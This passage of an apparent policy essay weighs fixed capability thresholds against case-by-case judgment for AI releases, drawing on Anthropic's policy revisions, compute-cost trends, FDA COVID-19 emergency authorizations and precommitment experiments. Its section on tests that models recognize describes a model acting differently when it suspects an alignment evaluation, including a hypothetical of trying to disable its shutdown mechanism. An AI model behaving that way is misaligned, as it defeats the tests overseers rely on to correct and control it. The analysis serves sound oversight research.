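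The original idea was that a model would cross a recognizable line, that developers would see it coming and prepare, and that crossing it would help persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line. A developer stops being able to show that a model is safe before it can show that the model is dangerous, and the period in between may be long. More research may not close this gap quickly, because by the time a trial lasting most of a year produces results, the company has probably replaced the model that the participants used.

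A threshold can still work in this gap if it requires stronger evidence for more expensive responses. Suppose a dangerous model would do $100 million of harm. If a $5 million filter would prevent it, the filter is worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5 percent. If only a $50 million pause would prevent it, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. An evaluator who can only place the chance between 10 and 40 percent can therefore justify the filter but not the pause.

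By this test, Anthropic's threshold did reasonably well in 2025. It led to safeguards that the company could manage, without waiting for proof of danger. Anthropic would have found it much harder to act on the same uncertainty if that had meant stopping development, which was one of Karnofsky's reasons for rewriting the policy.

Someone judging case by case has the same inconclusive evidence as someone applying a rule. They can weigh it more finely than a rule allows, but if they want to release the model, they can also treat a lack of proof that it is dangerous as proof that it is safe. People can decide how much doubt justifies each response before they know anything about the model, and that decision need not change when a new model arrives.

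### Hazards missing from the list

How a policy treats doubt makes no difference if the policy doesn't cover the hazard. According to Williams and Freund, cyber operations were never a formal category in Anthropic's old policy, which listed them only as a capability under "active assessment". The version that Anthropic published on February 24, 2026 left them out without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have thought cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In April, Anthropic had to rely on its own judgment to restrict Mythos Preview, and hacking later became the most conspicuous AI hazard of the year.

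This is weaker evidence than it seems that nobody can write good thresholds in advance. Anthropic was already assessing cyberattacks and chose not to set a threshold for them. A rough number would have been enough, because Opus 4.6 would have fallen below any limit from 10 to 150 exploits on the Firefox test and Mythos Preview would have exceeded it. When ability jumps this far between models, including the hazard in the policy matters much more than setting an accurate number. The exact number would matter more if ability rose slowly and several models in a row scored near the limit.

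The February 2026 version also divided chemical and biological weapons into "novel" and "non-novel" ones, dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, and added sabotage by models with access to sensitive assets. It replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. The lower of the old two was a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

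The new threshold is harder to reach and harder to test, and the company no longer promises to make an affirmative case for safety at the lower one. An evaluator can give a model a junior researcher's tasks and see how many it completes, but can't run a year of AI progress twice, once with the model and once without it. Outsiders will therefore often find it hard to tell whether a company revising its thresholds is correcting a mistake or making the next trigger less likely.

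Safeguards have proved even harder to specify in advance than thresholds. Anthropic's old policy referred to a further level of protection for more capable models, but Williams and Freund say the company never clearly defined it. An if-then commitment that doesn't define the required safeguards is not really a rule, because someone still has to choose them after the model exists.

### Falling costs

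A numerical threshold can also go out of date even when everyone agrees about the hazard. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

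These are the costs of running a model, while the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is for training, so the 13-fold figure can't be applied to it directly. But even if the training needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, well below the threshold.

Meanwhile, the largest developers keep growing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for running models, not training them, but a fixed training threshold will probably catch more and more models that are unremarkable for their time. The threshold can therefore cover more models that it shouldn't while also missing more that it should cover.

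A regulator could lower the threshold automatically each year, but would have to know by how much. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of from about three to a thousand each year, depending on the test and the level. After two years, the prices implied by the lowest and highest estimates would differ by a factor of about 100,000. A regulator could not trust any formula written today across that range, so somebody has to revisit the threshold.

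Capability thresholds hold up better, because a count of working exploits means the same thing whatever the exploits cost to produce. But as that cost falls, more people can afford to produce them. The thousand runs that found the old OpenBSD flaw and others cost under $20,000. If costs keep falling 13-fold a year, the same work will cost about $1,500 in a year and $120 in two. A rule could allow for this by including a budget, for example by restricting any model that produces fifty exploits for less than $20,000. As computing became cheaper, the rule would cover weaker models without anyone amending it.

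That would handle falling costs but not the spread of the models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier on several general measures. The lag may be longer for particular dangerous skills. If it is about the same, withholding an ability from the public delays its spread by roughly a year, and a threshold is useful for about that long. An industry-wide rule that needs nearly ten months to justify the work of drafting it would barely do so in that time. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws the model finds.

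### Tests that models recognize

Every capability threshold and every rule about how a model tends to behave depends on a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

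If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that does not show that it behaved differently as a result, but it makes good results harder to interpret. Suppose a rule forbids release if a model tries to disable its shutdown mechanism in more than 5 percent of tests. A model recognizes 96 tests in 100 and behaves perfectly in all of them, then misbehaves in two of the other four. It scores 2 percent and passes. In ordinary use, with no reason to suspect a test, it might misbehave half the time. These numbers are made up and rather extreme, but the rule would give the same result for this model as for one that misbehaved 2 percent of the time in ordinary use.

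Tests of ability are less vulnerable to models that recognize them, because such a model can mislead only by underperforming. A high score is still good evidence of danger, since a model can't fake 181 working exploits. But a low score is less informative than it used to be, which is a problem for capability thresholds because they permit a release when the score is low.

Unlike a rule that mentions only the score, a person judging the case can discount a result that looks too good, but she then needs other evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes safety as increasingly dependent on oversight at several stages, from audits before deployment to monitoring in use and investigation after incidents. Monitoring could reveal behavior that the tests missed, and a developer could then restrict a hosted model, but not one whose weights it had already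 released.

Whoever writes a threshold can specify in advance how to treat an unreliable test result, such as one from a model that recognizes it is being tested. If an unreliable result counts as a pass, a developer benefits when its model recognizes tests. If it counts as a failure, a developer whose models nearly always recognize tests can't release any of them until someone invents a better test, so it has a strong reason to help pay for one.

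## What pressure does to case-by-case decisions: emergency drug and vaccine authorizations

AI developers have made too few release decisions in public to show how much pressure affects such decisions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made many. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it had to decide quickly whether to let people use hundreds of medical products that nobody had fully tested, while patients were dying and the president was demanding results. The same law covered every product, but the FDA published firm criteria for some beforehand and judged others as they came, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches.

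### A lower bar for emergencies

Before approving a new drug, the FDA requires thorough safety tests and "substantial evidence" that the drug works. An emergency use authorization (EUA) lets a company distribute an unapproved product, or an approved one for a new use, on much weaker evidence. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS), lists the conditions. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, with no adequate, approved and available alternative. The FDA must also find it reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

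"May be effective" is a loose standard, and the FDA can turn down a product that meets it. The agency can also attach conditions to an EUA, change them later, or revoke the EUA. Even if it isn't revoked, an EUA ends when the emergency does.

Emergency use authorization grew out of a dispute about the anthrax vaccine. In 1998 the Department of Defense began requiring its 2.5 million active and reserve service members to be vaccinated. The FDA had approved the vaccine for anthrax contracted through the skin, but the department feared that an enemy might spread anthrax through the air. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) recounts that six service members sued in 2003. A federal court stopped the program because the department had neither asked for each person's consent nor obtained a presidential waiver. Eight days later the FDA declared the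 vaccine effective regardless of how a person was exposed, but the court eventually threw out that decision because the agency had not followed its own procedures.

Congress created the emergency use authorization (EUA) in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004. The first EUA, issued in 2005, allowed the anthrax vaccination program to resume. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *From 9/11 to COVID-19* (2021), the record shows that Congress was thinking about bioterrorism, not a natural pandemic.

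The EUA is in effect an escape clause in the approval rules. Lohmann's analysis of central banks suggests that such a clause works best when the decision-maker loses something by using it, and here the formal loss is small. The health secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, declares that circumstances justify EUAs, and the FDA's commissioner also serves the president. Manufacturers risk little, since a 2005 law protects them from almost all lawsuits over emergency products. The FDA mainly risks its reputation, which Parasidis and colleagues, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, consider a critical source of its power.

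The FDA issued 22 emergency use authorizations during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and more than 400 for COVID-19 between February 4, 2020 and March 8, 2021. The best-known cases are unrepresentative. Parasidis and colleagues chose theirs to highlight problems, and they note that 27 authorizations for ventilators and similar devices raised few concerns, if any. The cases below can therefore show how pressure affects a decision, but not how often it leads to a bad one.

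### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 19, 2020, President Trump publicly promoted two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, as safe and effective against COVID-19. Nine days later the FDA authorized both. The evidence came from a randomized study of 30 patients, which had found little or no effect, and a nonrandomized study of 36 patients. The FDA already knew that the drugs could cause serious heart rhythm problems.

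Rick Bright, who ran the federal agency that formally requested the authorization, later filed a whistleblower complaint alleging relentless political pressure. By his account, he sought the EUA to prevent a nationwide program he thought would be worse, one that would have given far more people access to the drugs. If so, the authorization was partly a successful way of resisting that pressure, though it doesn't look that way to outsiders.

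The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. By then a large randomized trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, shorten hospital stays or keep patients off ventilators.

Patrizia Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's drug center, defended the original decision at a workshop in October 2021. "There was no standard of care, patients were dying in hospitals," she said, according to the National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). She added that the EUA covered only certain hospitalized patients who could not join a trial, and that the agency revoked it when new data came in.

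Her defense explains why the FDA would accept weak evidence for some drug, but not why it chose this one when the better of the two studies weighed against the drug. The president's endorsement is the obvious explanation, though the timing is only circumstantial evidence. The EUA may also have done less harm than its fame suggests. American doctors wrote nearly 500,000 prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine, but they could already prescribe it for COVID-19 on their own judgment because the FDA had approved it for other diseases.

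If the FDA had adopted a modest rule in February, authorizing no drug without at least one randomized trial showing a benefit, the rule would have blocked hydroxychloroquine. It would still have allowed remdesivir, an antiviral drug that the FDA authorized on May 1. In a trial of more than 1,000 hospitalized patients, those who recovered took an average of 11 days on remdesivir and 15 on a placebo. But the World Health Organization's much larger trial later found that remdesivir had little or no effect on deaths or time in hospital. The rule would have excluded drugs with the weakest evidence, but it would not have guaranteed that the drugs it allowed were worth using.

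### Antibody tests

Antibody tests check blood for signs of a past infection. On March 16, 2020, the FDA announced that manufacturers could sell such tests for COVID-19 without an EUA, as long as they checked the tests themselves, labeled them properly and notified the agency. Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA they would do so, and by the end of April 164 had, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA leaders recount flaws in 2020's open-door policy for COVID-19 antibody tests*.

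Many of the tests worked badly, and some sellers falsely claimed that the FDA had authorized them. On May 4 the agency changed its policy. Commercial manufacturers now had to apply for an EUA within ten business days, and the FDA had set performance thresholds (Shah and Shuren, 2020, *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*).

The FDA had opened a separate government validation scheme a week earlier, and its requirements help explain the numbers. A test had to detect antibodies in 90 percent of samples that contained them and give a negative result in 95 percent of samples that did not. RAPS's *FDA creates umbrella emergency pathway for COVID-19* reports that government laboratories would try each test on at least 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without.

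These thresholds are less demanding than they sound. Suppose that 2 percent of a town's 10,000 residents have had the virus. A test that just meets both thresholds will correctly identify 180 of the 200 people who were infected, but it will also give positive results to 490 who weren't, so nearly three in four positive results will be wrong. Eighty samples is also a small number. A test that is right about only 90 percent of uninfected people has roughly a 9 percent chance of making four or fewer errors in 80 samples, and so of passing the 95 percent threshold by luck. Still, the thresholds gave the FDA a clear basis for removing bad tests, which it had lacked in March.

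Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, and his colleague Timothy Stenzel wrote in February 2021 that the March policy had been "flawed". MedTech Dive quotes them as saying that government officials "touting the potential usefulness of these tests for reopening the economy" had helped flood the market. They concluded that the FDA should authorize such tests before anyone sells them.

The March policy was the opposite of case-by-case judgment, though people sometimes cite this episode against that approach. It was a general rule that allowed the sale of every test meeting a few formal conditions, and nobody judged any test before it went on sale. Officials understandably adopted the rule in a hurry because they wanted to learn how far the virus had spread. A rule written under pressure can be as bad as an individual decision made under pressure, and this one applied to 164 manufacturers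 at once.

### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection, and doctors hoped that its antibodies would help new patients. By mid-August 2020, more than 97,000 Americans had received it outside a controlled trial. The main evidence was a Mayo Clinic study of over 35,000 of them. Among patients treated within three days of diagnosis, 8.7 percent died within a week, compared with 11.9 percent of those treated later. But every patient in the study received plasma, so nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to the treatment.

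Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, who led the relevant government research institutes, advised the FDA to be cautious. The president called the delay a "deep state" plot against his reelection. On August 23, the eve of the Republican convention, the FDA issued the EUA without any new evidence that plasma worked. That day its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said plasma would save 35 lives in 100. In the study's main comparison, the difference was about three deaths per 100 patients. Hahn soon apologized and said he should have described a relative reduction in risk, not an absolute one. Parasidis and colleagues say that description did not fit the data either.

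Three months later a randomized trial found no significant difference in deaths between plasma and a placebo. In March 2021 the National Institutes of Health stopped its own trial in patients with mild and moderate illness because plasma brought no significant benefit.

The main harm was lost time. Researchers struggled to recruit for randomized trials when patients could get plasma without risking a placebo, and the EUA made this worse. To see how much the delay can matter, suppose a treatment has a 40 percent chance of saving 100 lives a week and a 60 percent chance of causing 50 deaths a week. On average it saves 10 lives a week (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50), so its expected benefits outweigh its risks. Once a trial has shown whether the treatment works, doctors will use it only if it does, and the average rises to 40 lives a week (0.4 × 100).

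| Decision | Lives saved before the trial reports | Lives saved afterward | Total over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an 8-week trial | 0 | 1,760 | 1,760 |
| Authorize now; trial still takes 8 weeks | 80 | 1,760 | 1,840 |
| Authorize now; trial takes 26 weeks | 260 | 1,040 | 1,300 |

Early authorization is the best choice if the trial goes ahead on schedule and the worst if it doesn't. Someone applying the EUA test could easily miss this by weighing only the treatment's own benefits and risks. The figures are invented, and plasma's critics did not claim that it killed patients on this scale. But several advisers warned the FDA at the time that an EUA would make the necessary trials harder to run.

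### Vaccines

The FDA handled vaccines differently. In June 2020, before any company had results from a large trial, it published guidance that a COVID-19 vaccine should prevent at least 50 percent of cases in a placebo-controlled trial. It later added that safety data should follow the median participant for at least two months after the last dose. The EUA law required neither criterion, and such guidance is not legally binding.

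No amount of effort could shorten the two months, which made an authorization before the November 3 election very unlikely. In late September the commissioner told a Senate committee that the FDA would want nearly as much evidence as for full approval. The president said the White House could override the agency, and in early October the White House tried to. The FDA disclosed its criteria anyway, in the briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. On October 6 the White House gave way and the FDA published the guidance, which the president called a "political hit job".

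In November Pfizer and Moderna reported that their vaccines had cut infections by 95 and 94.5 percent. Pfizer's trial had 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, and the vaccine would still have been 50 percent effective with 81 cases in the vaccinated group. On December 10 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 4 in favor of Pfizer's vaccine. The next morning, according to press reports, the White House told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorize it by the end of the day. The FDA authorized it that evening and Moderna's vaccine a week later. The agency denied that pressure had affected its review or timing. If the reports are right, pressure sped up the decision by hours at most and did not change what evidence the FDA required.

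The best evidence in the record for fixing criteria in advance is that the same FDA center, under the same commissioner and president, gave way to pressure over plasma but resisted it over vaccines. It published the October criteria for vaccines only six weeks after authorizing plasma.

But the vaccine and plasma cases differed in more than the published criteria. Vaccines go to healthy people, so everybody expected more caution. The companies had also run randomized trials with tens of thousands of participants, while plasma had no comparable trial to which a criterion could apply. And the plasma affair had made people wary. In an August 2020 survey, 78 percent of Americans thought politics was driving vaccine approval, which gave the FDA and the manufacturers a strong reason to visibly follow a strict procedure. Because the vaccines turned out to be excellent, nobody knows whether the criteria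 would have held if a president had wanted a vaccine that was 45 percent effective.

The criteria also left much to judgment, because they set only a minimum. The advisers still had to consider people with severe allergies, and 16- and 17-year-olds, of whom Pfizer's trial had included only 153. This resembles the capped discretion that did best in the delegation example, where the decision-maker could choose freely on one side of a fixed limit.

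The 50 percent criterion was rather crude because a vaccine could meet it by preventing mild illness, even if nobody had shown that it prevented hospitalization or death. Critics pointed this out in September 2020. The vaccines did turn out to prevent severe disease, but the criterion had not ensured that they would.

The criteria also caused a harmful delay. Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine on December 2, nine days before the United States did, at a time when COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day. The first doses were few and took weeks to protect anyone, so the delay probably led to far fewer deaths than that figure might suggest.

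Regulators do not always enforce a number they have published. The FDA generally expected diagnostic tests, which detect a current infection, to correctly identify at least 95 percent of infected people. Abbott's ID Now, a test that gave results in as little as five minutes, missed up to 20 percent in some studies after it went on sale. The FDA issued a warning but left the authorization in place. By mid-June 2020 HHS had spent over $200 million on these tests, and the White House was using them to screen visitors. The FDA may have been right, because a fast test that misses one case in five can be better than an accurate one that takes days. Still, it held to the 95 percent figure much less firmly than to its vaccine criteria. One likely reason is that it applied the vaccine criteria before anyone had received a dose, whereas enforcing the 95 percent figure would have meant taking the Abbott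 test away from people who already relied on it.

### When the requirement was the problem

Unlike the mistakes described so far, the FDA's first serious mistake of the pandemic was authorizing too little. On February 4, 2020, it issued an EUA for a diagnostic test developed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC sent the test to 50 state and local public health agencies, and no more than eight could confirm that it worked. The CDC took eight days to announce the problem and weeks to fix it. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that laboratories had no other authorized test they could use during that time.

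University and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests. The FDA generally let certified laboratories use tests they had developed without its review, but in the emergency it required an EUA. The emergency declaration for tests therefore made approval easier for commercial manufacturers but added a requirement for these laboratories. The FDA waited until the end of February to let them start testing before it had reviewed their applications. If infections doubled every week, they would have grown eightfold during a three-week delay in testing.

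FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* blames the authorization requirement for the delay, and some legal scholars argued that the FDA lacked the power to impose it. But the requirement had a purpose. Pew's *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) reports that when the FDA later reviewed a sample of the laboratories' applications, it found design or validation problems in nearly two-thirds. The agency helped many of these laboratories correct the problems.

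South Korea's experience suggests that review need not cause such delays. National Academies reports Shuren's view that South Korea and the United States validated tests in similar ways. But South Korea had prepared tests for rapid development before the pandemic, stockpiled supplies and guaranteed purchases. It also gave developers earlier access to patient samples, checked the tests' performance centrally and accepted applications for only one month. The FDA accepted every application, and many poor ones came from developers who had never dealt with the agency before.

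The American delay is therefore evidence against requiring permission without preparing to grant it quickly. It is less clearly evidence against fixed criteria, because the FDA was judging each test separately. A published threshold and a government laboratory ready to apply it might have let good tests through sooner. Where the episode does count against rigidity is in the presumption that a test stays off the market until someone has reviewed it. That presumption was reasonable when officials expected the CDC's test to work, but it became very harmful once that test failed, and the FDA was slow to notice. (Officials who expect the blame for a bad product may also find it easier to wait.)

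### Deadlines

Another rule may have made the FDA's judgment worse by limiting the time for it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the FDA aims to finish its reviews by set dates. The usual targets later became ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals had bunched up in the weeks just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a severe warning on the label.

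Very few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the authors had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no significant difference. The authors corrected errors in their data and said the association remained. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

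Differences in how hard the drugs were to review do not easily explain the finding. Reviewers may finish easy cases early and take until the deadline over hard ones, and the hard cases may be the drugs most likely to cause trouble. But then the drugs that missed their deadlines should have caused at least as much trouble, and those drugs were in the comparison group. The finding is suggestive, but the data are disputed and few drugs were withdrawn, so it is unwise to rely on the exact size of the effect.

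If the effect is real, it doesn't clearly favor either fixed rules or case-by-case judgment. The deadline was a fixed rule, and it made reviews faster, as intended. But it set only when the FDA had to decide, so the pressure fell on the agency's judgment about what to decide. A rule about the evidence, such as the two months of follow-up, counters that pressure by giving reviewers a reason to wait that they don't have to defend again each time. A waiting period before an AI release would do the same.

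### Proposals for reform

Parasidis and colleagues would keep the EUA but give the FDA less room to issue one on thin evidence. They want manufacturers to complete more exacting trials first and to measure important outcomes, such as whether a vaccine prevents transmission and severe disease. Every EUA would require follow-up studies, and the FDA would have to reexamine each authorization on a preset schedule. For tests and other devices, the agency would publish general guidance on accuracy. It would normally authorize foreign-made devices only when someone can inspect the factory or the goods. The FDA could do most of this under its existing powers, but Parasidis and colleagues also suggest that Congress write some of it into law, including a stricter standard for vaccines.

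They concede that these reforms would sometimes make people wait longer for products. In the worked example, however, the most valuable one would not delay anyone. The FDA would authorize the treatment only on condition that the trial continues on schedule, so patients would get it at once and the trial would still end in week eight. Such a condition might not work, because patients can refuse a placebo and the FDA has often struggled to make companies finish the studies it requires after approving a drug.

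The fixed intervals also make it easier to review a decision under pressure, because the date is set in advance. The law requires the FDA to review its EUAs "periodically", so someone has to choose when to reopen a decision that the president has praised.

At the 2021 workshop, FDA officials resisted large changes. Peter Marks, who ran the center responsible for vaccines, asked for "minor redecoration not renovation". He said the agency had made some errors and that science had ultimately corrected them. Luciana Borio, a former government health official, also opposed new limits on the FDA's powers, though she thought it had authorized some treatments too early. Peter Lurie, of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, responded to the case for flexibility by saying that, as far as anyone could tell, flexibility "only went one way—bringing products to market". He admitted that nobody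 outside the FDA knew what it had rejected, which makes his claim hard to test.

Marks was right that hydroxychloroquine and plasma both lost their credibility within months. But it took large randomized trials to discredit them, and the decision on plasma had made such trials harder to run. The prospect of scientific correction justifies allowing a mistake only if the mistake doesn't interfere with the research needed to correct it.

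### From medicines to AI models

The strongest vaccine evidence came from randomized trials. Pfizer could give half of more than 40,000 volunteers a placebo and count infections, so a criterion of 50 percent efficacy had a clear meaning. AI developers cannot run a comparable experiment, because they cannot release a model in half the world's cities and keep it out of the other half to compare the number of cyberattacks. Researchers do run randomized trials of whether a model helps people with a dangerous task, but these measure what users can do, much as a laboratory test measures antibodies rather than illness. They do not measure how much harm follows when millions of people have access.

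This weakens the case for numerical criteria in AI, because they are only as reliable as the measurements behind them. It also weakens the case for relying on decision-makers to correct their own mistakes. The FDA revoked the hydroxychloroquine authorization because a trial produced a clear result. But after a rise in cyberattacks, people could argue for years about which model was responsible, and a decision-maker who preferred not to withdraw a model would usually find reasons to doubt that it was.

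Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes an unproven drug may die of it, but may also benefit and can usually refuse it, which is largely why people accept weak evidence when someone is seriously ill. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients inside never agreed to that risk and may never have used the model. The closest medical parallel is probably the antibody test, since people who wrongly believe they are immune may infect others. FDA officials also regretted their leniency most plainly in that case.

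The FDA can keep an EUA narrow at first and revoke it at any time, which limits the harm from a mistake. A developer can likewise limit access to a hosted AI model and withdraw it later, but can't withdraw open weights. In the worked example, a treatment that nobody could withdraw would save 10 lives a week, or 520 over the year, while waiting would save 1,760. The trial results would still arrive in week eight, but nobody could act on a bad one. If the FDA couldn't revoke EUAs, it would need far better evidence before issuing one, and the same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights.

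Speed can matter as much in AI as it did in the pandemic. When the CDC's test failed, public health officials could not see an outbreak that was already spreading. Similarly, a slow review of a model that finds software flaws could leave hospitals exposed to attackers who already have a similar one. A government that wants to examine AI models before release could follow South Korea's example by building its tests, hiring evaluators and agreeing on access with developers before it needs them.

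The largest difference between drug authorizations and AI releases is who decides. FDA reviewers do not profit from the drugs they authorize. The pressure on them came from outside, mainly from the White House, and officials could resist it by publishing their criteria or appealing to independent advisers. The people who judge an AI model usually work for the company that will sell it, as if Pfizer decided whether its own vaccine was ready. Pressure would therefore probably distort a company's decisions about its own models more than it distorted the FDA's decisions. The FDA's record is a better guide to what would happen if a government agency decided when to release models.

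## Whether precommitments hold: savings contracts, budget rules and central banks

The FDA published an accuracy figure for diagnostic tests and criteria for vaccines, but it kept only to the vaccine criteria. So a developer deciding whether to pay for safeguards has to guess whether a published rule will hold when it becomes hard to keep. Individuals face the same problem with promises to themselves, and researchers have tested some of their solutions in randomized experiments. Governments have tried to bind themselves on budgets and monetary policy, where the evidence is less clear but the stakes are closer to those in AI.

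### Ulysses and the mast

A precommitment is a step that removes or penalizes an option one expects to be tempted by later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any order to release him. When he hears the song, he demands to be untied, but they keep rowing.

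The economist Thomas Schelling used an example of two travelers to explain when someone would need a precommitment. Both know they will want to watch the late movie. The first books a hotel room with a television, which is ordinary planning. The second asks for a room without one because, as Schelling (1982) puts it in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, he prefers now to frustrate his own later preferences.

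Schelling also asked which of the two selves other people should obey. In an early film of *Moby Dick*, three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith brings a hot iron to the stump of his leg. Ahab understands the stakes and begs them to stop, yet nobody thinks they should have let him go. Schelling found other cases harder and admitted that he was not an impartial judge, because he wrote only when he was awake and never as the self that would rather stay in bed.

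A company that drops a limit on its models may be giving in to the temptation the limit was meant to guard against, or it may have learned that the limit was a mistake. Ulysses had an easier problem when he had himself tied to the mast, because he knew what the temptation would be and that it would end once his ship had passed the Sirens' island. A company writing a safety policy can't be sure what temptations it will face or whether they will end.

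### Four kinds of device

*Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) lists over a dozen tricks people use on themselves. Most fall into four groups, each with a counterpart for an AI developer.

| Device | Everyday example | For an AI developer | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the option | Throw the car keys into the darkness | Delete a dangerous model's weights | The developer trains another model |
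| Put a price on it | Pay $100 to a politician you despise for each cigarette | Forfeit a deposit after releasing a model without the promised safeguards | The price is too low |
| Hand the choice to someone else | Let a friend hold the keys | Give an outside body a veto over release | The outsider gives in, or the developer replaces it |
| Stake your reputation | Exercise with a friend who will notice your absence | Publish the policy | Nobody notices, or nobody minds |

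Removing the option is the strongest device, but it is of little use here. The least reversible step in releasing a model is publishing its weights, which removes the option of holding back. A developer that wants to bind itself to caution has to rely mainly on the other three devices.

### Do groups bind themselves?

Many writers have described constitutions as the mast a nation ties itself to. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), by the political theorist Jon Elster, quotes a version of the idea from Spinoza, who noted that kings tell their judges to ignore even royal commands that break established law.

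Elster once thought of constitutions as essentially self-binding, but changed his mind. He credits his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had remarked that political actors only ever want to tie other people's hands, not their own (Elster 2000, *Preface and Acknowledgments*). Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He pointed out that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

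Seip's remark fits many AI policies fairly well. A safety team may want a firm threshold because it expects to lose arguments with the sales department. Founders may want to restrain their successors, and a cautious company may hope that its policy will become law and bind its rivals. None of these motives makes the rule a bad one. But the people it restrains never asked for it, so they have no reason to be grateful for it later, and they will probably change it if they come to control the policy.

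### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

The experiments concern individuals, who at least want to bind themselves. In 2003 a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao began offering some of its clients a savings account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary account, so all it added was the restriction on withdrawals. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, reports that 202 of 710 clients, or 28 percent, opened one. Clients could withdraw early only with a hospital bill, a death certificate or official proof of having moved away, and nobody did so in the first six months.

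After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to get the offer, including those who turned the account down, than in a control group. The difference was 81 percent of the offer group's starting savings. The estimate is imprecise, and the offer group did not do clearly better on average than a third group, which had only been visited and encouraged to save. But clients in the offer group were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group, and 6 points more likely than the visited group, to have increased their savings at all.

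The lock held, but it could protect only the money that clients deposited, and half of them never added to their opening deposit. Of the 62 who had chosen a target amount, six reached it within the year.

The same bank later tried a contract for a harder problem, quitting smoking. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes how the bank's staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them the contract. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who passed got the money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. Only 11 percent of those offered the contract signed, but they put at risk an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

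Two-thirds of the signers failed. Even so, smokers who had been offered the contract were at least 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass another test at 12 months, when no money depended on it. Since only about 9 to 15 percent of the control group passed, this is a large effect. (Karlan was president of a company that sells such contracts online, and Zinman advised it.)

Giné and colleagues trust the 12-month result more than the six-month one because the bank gave smokers only a day or two's notice of the later test. It arranged the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, and a smoker could pass by abstaining for a few days. An AI developer that knows exactly when and how an outsider will test its model could game the test in a similar way.

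In a third experiment, at another bank on the same island, savers chose their own penalty. They promised to make fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits and named a sum that would go to charity if they stopped. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found that 27 percent of those offered the contract took it. By the date of their savings goals, people offered the contract had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved 27 pesos. But 55 percent of the signers defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the opening deposit.

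Most people either stopped at once or finished. Bad luck doesn't explain this pattern well, because illness or a lost job would have interrupted plans at all stages. John suggests that the penalties were too small. An earlier draft, *When Commitment Fails* (John 2015), adds that 80 percent of signers chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. People who seemed to understand their own weakness were less likely to sign, but those who signed chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

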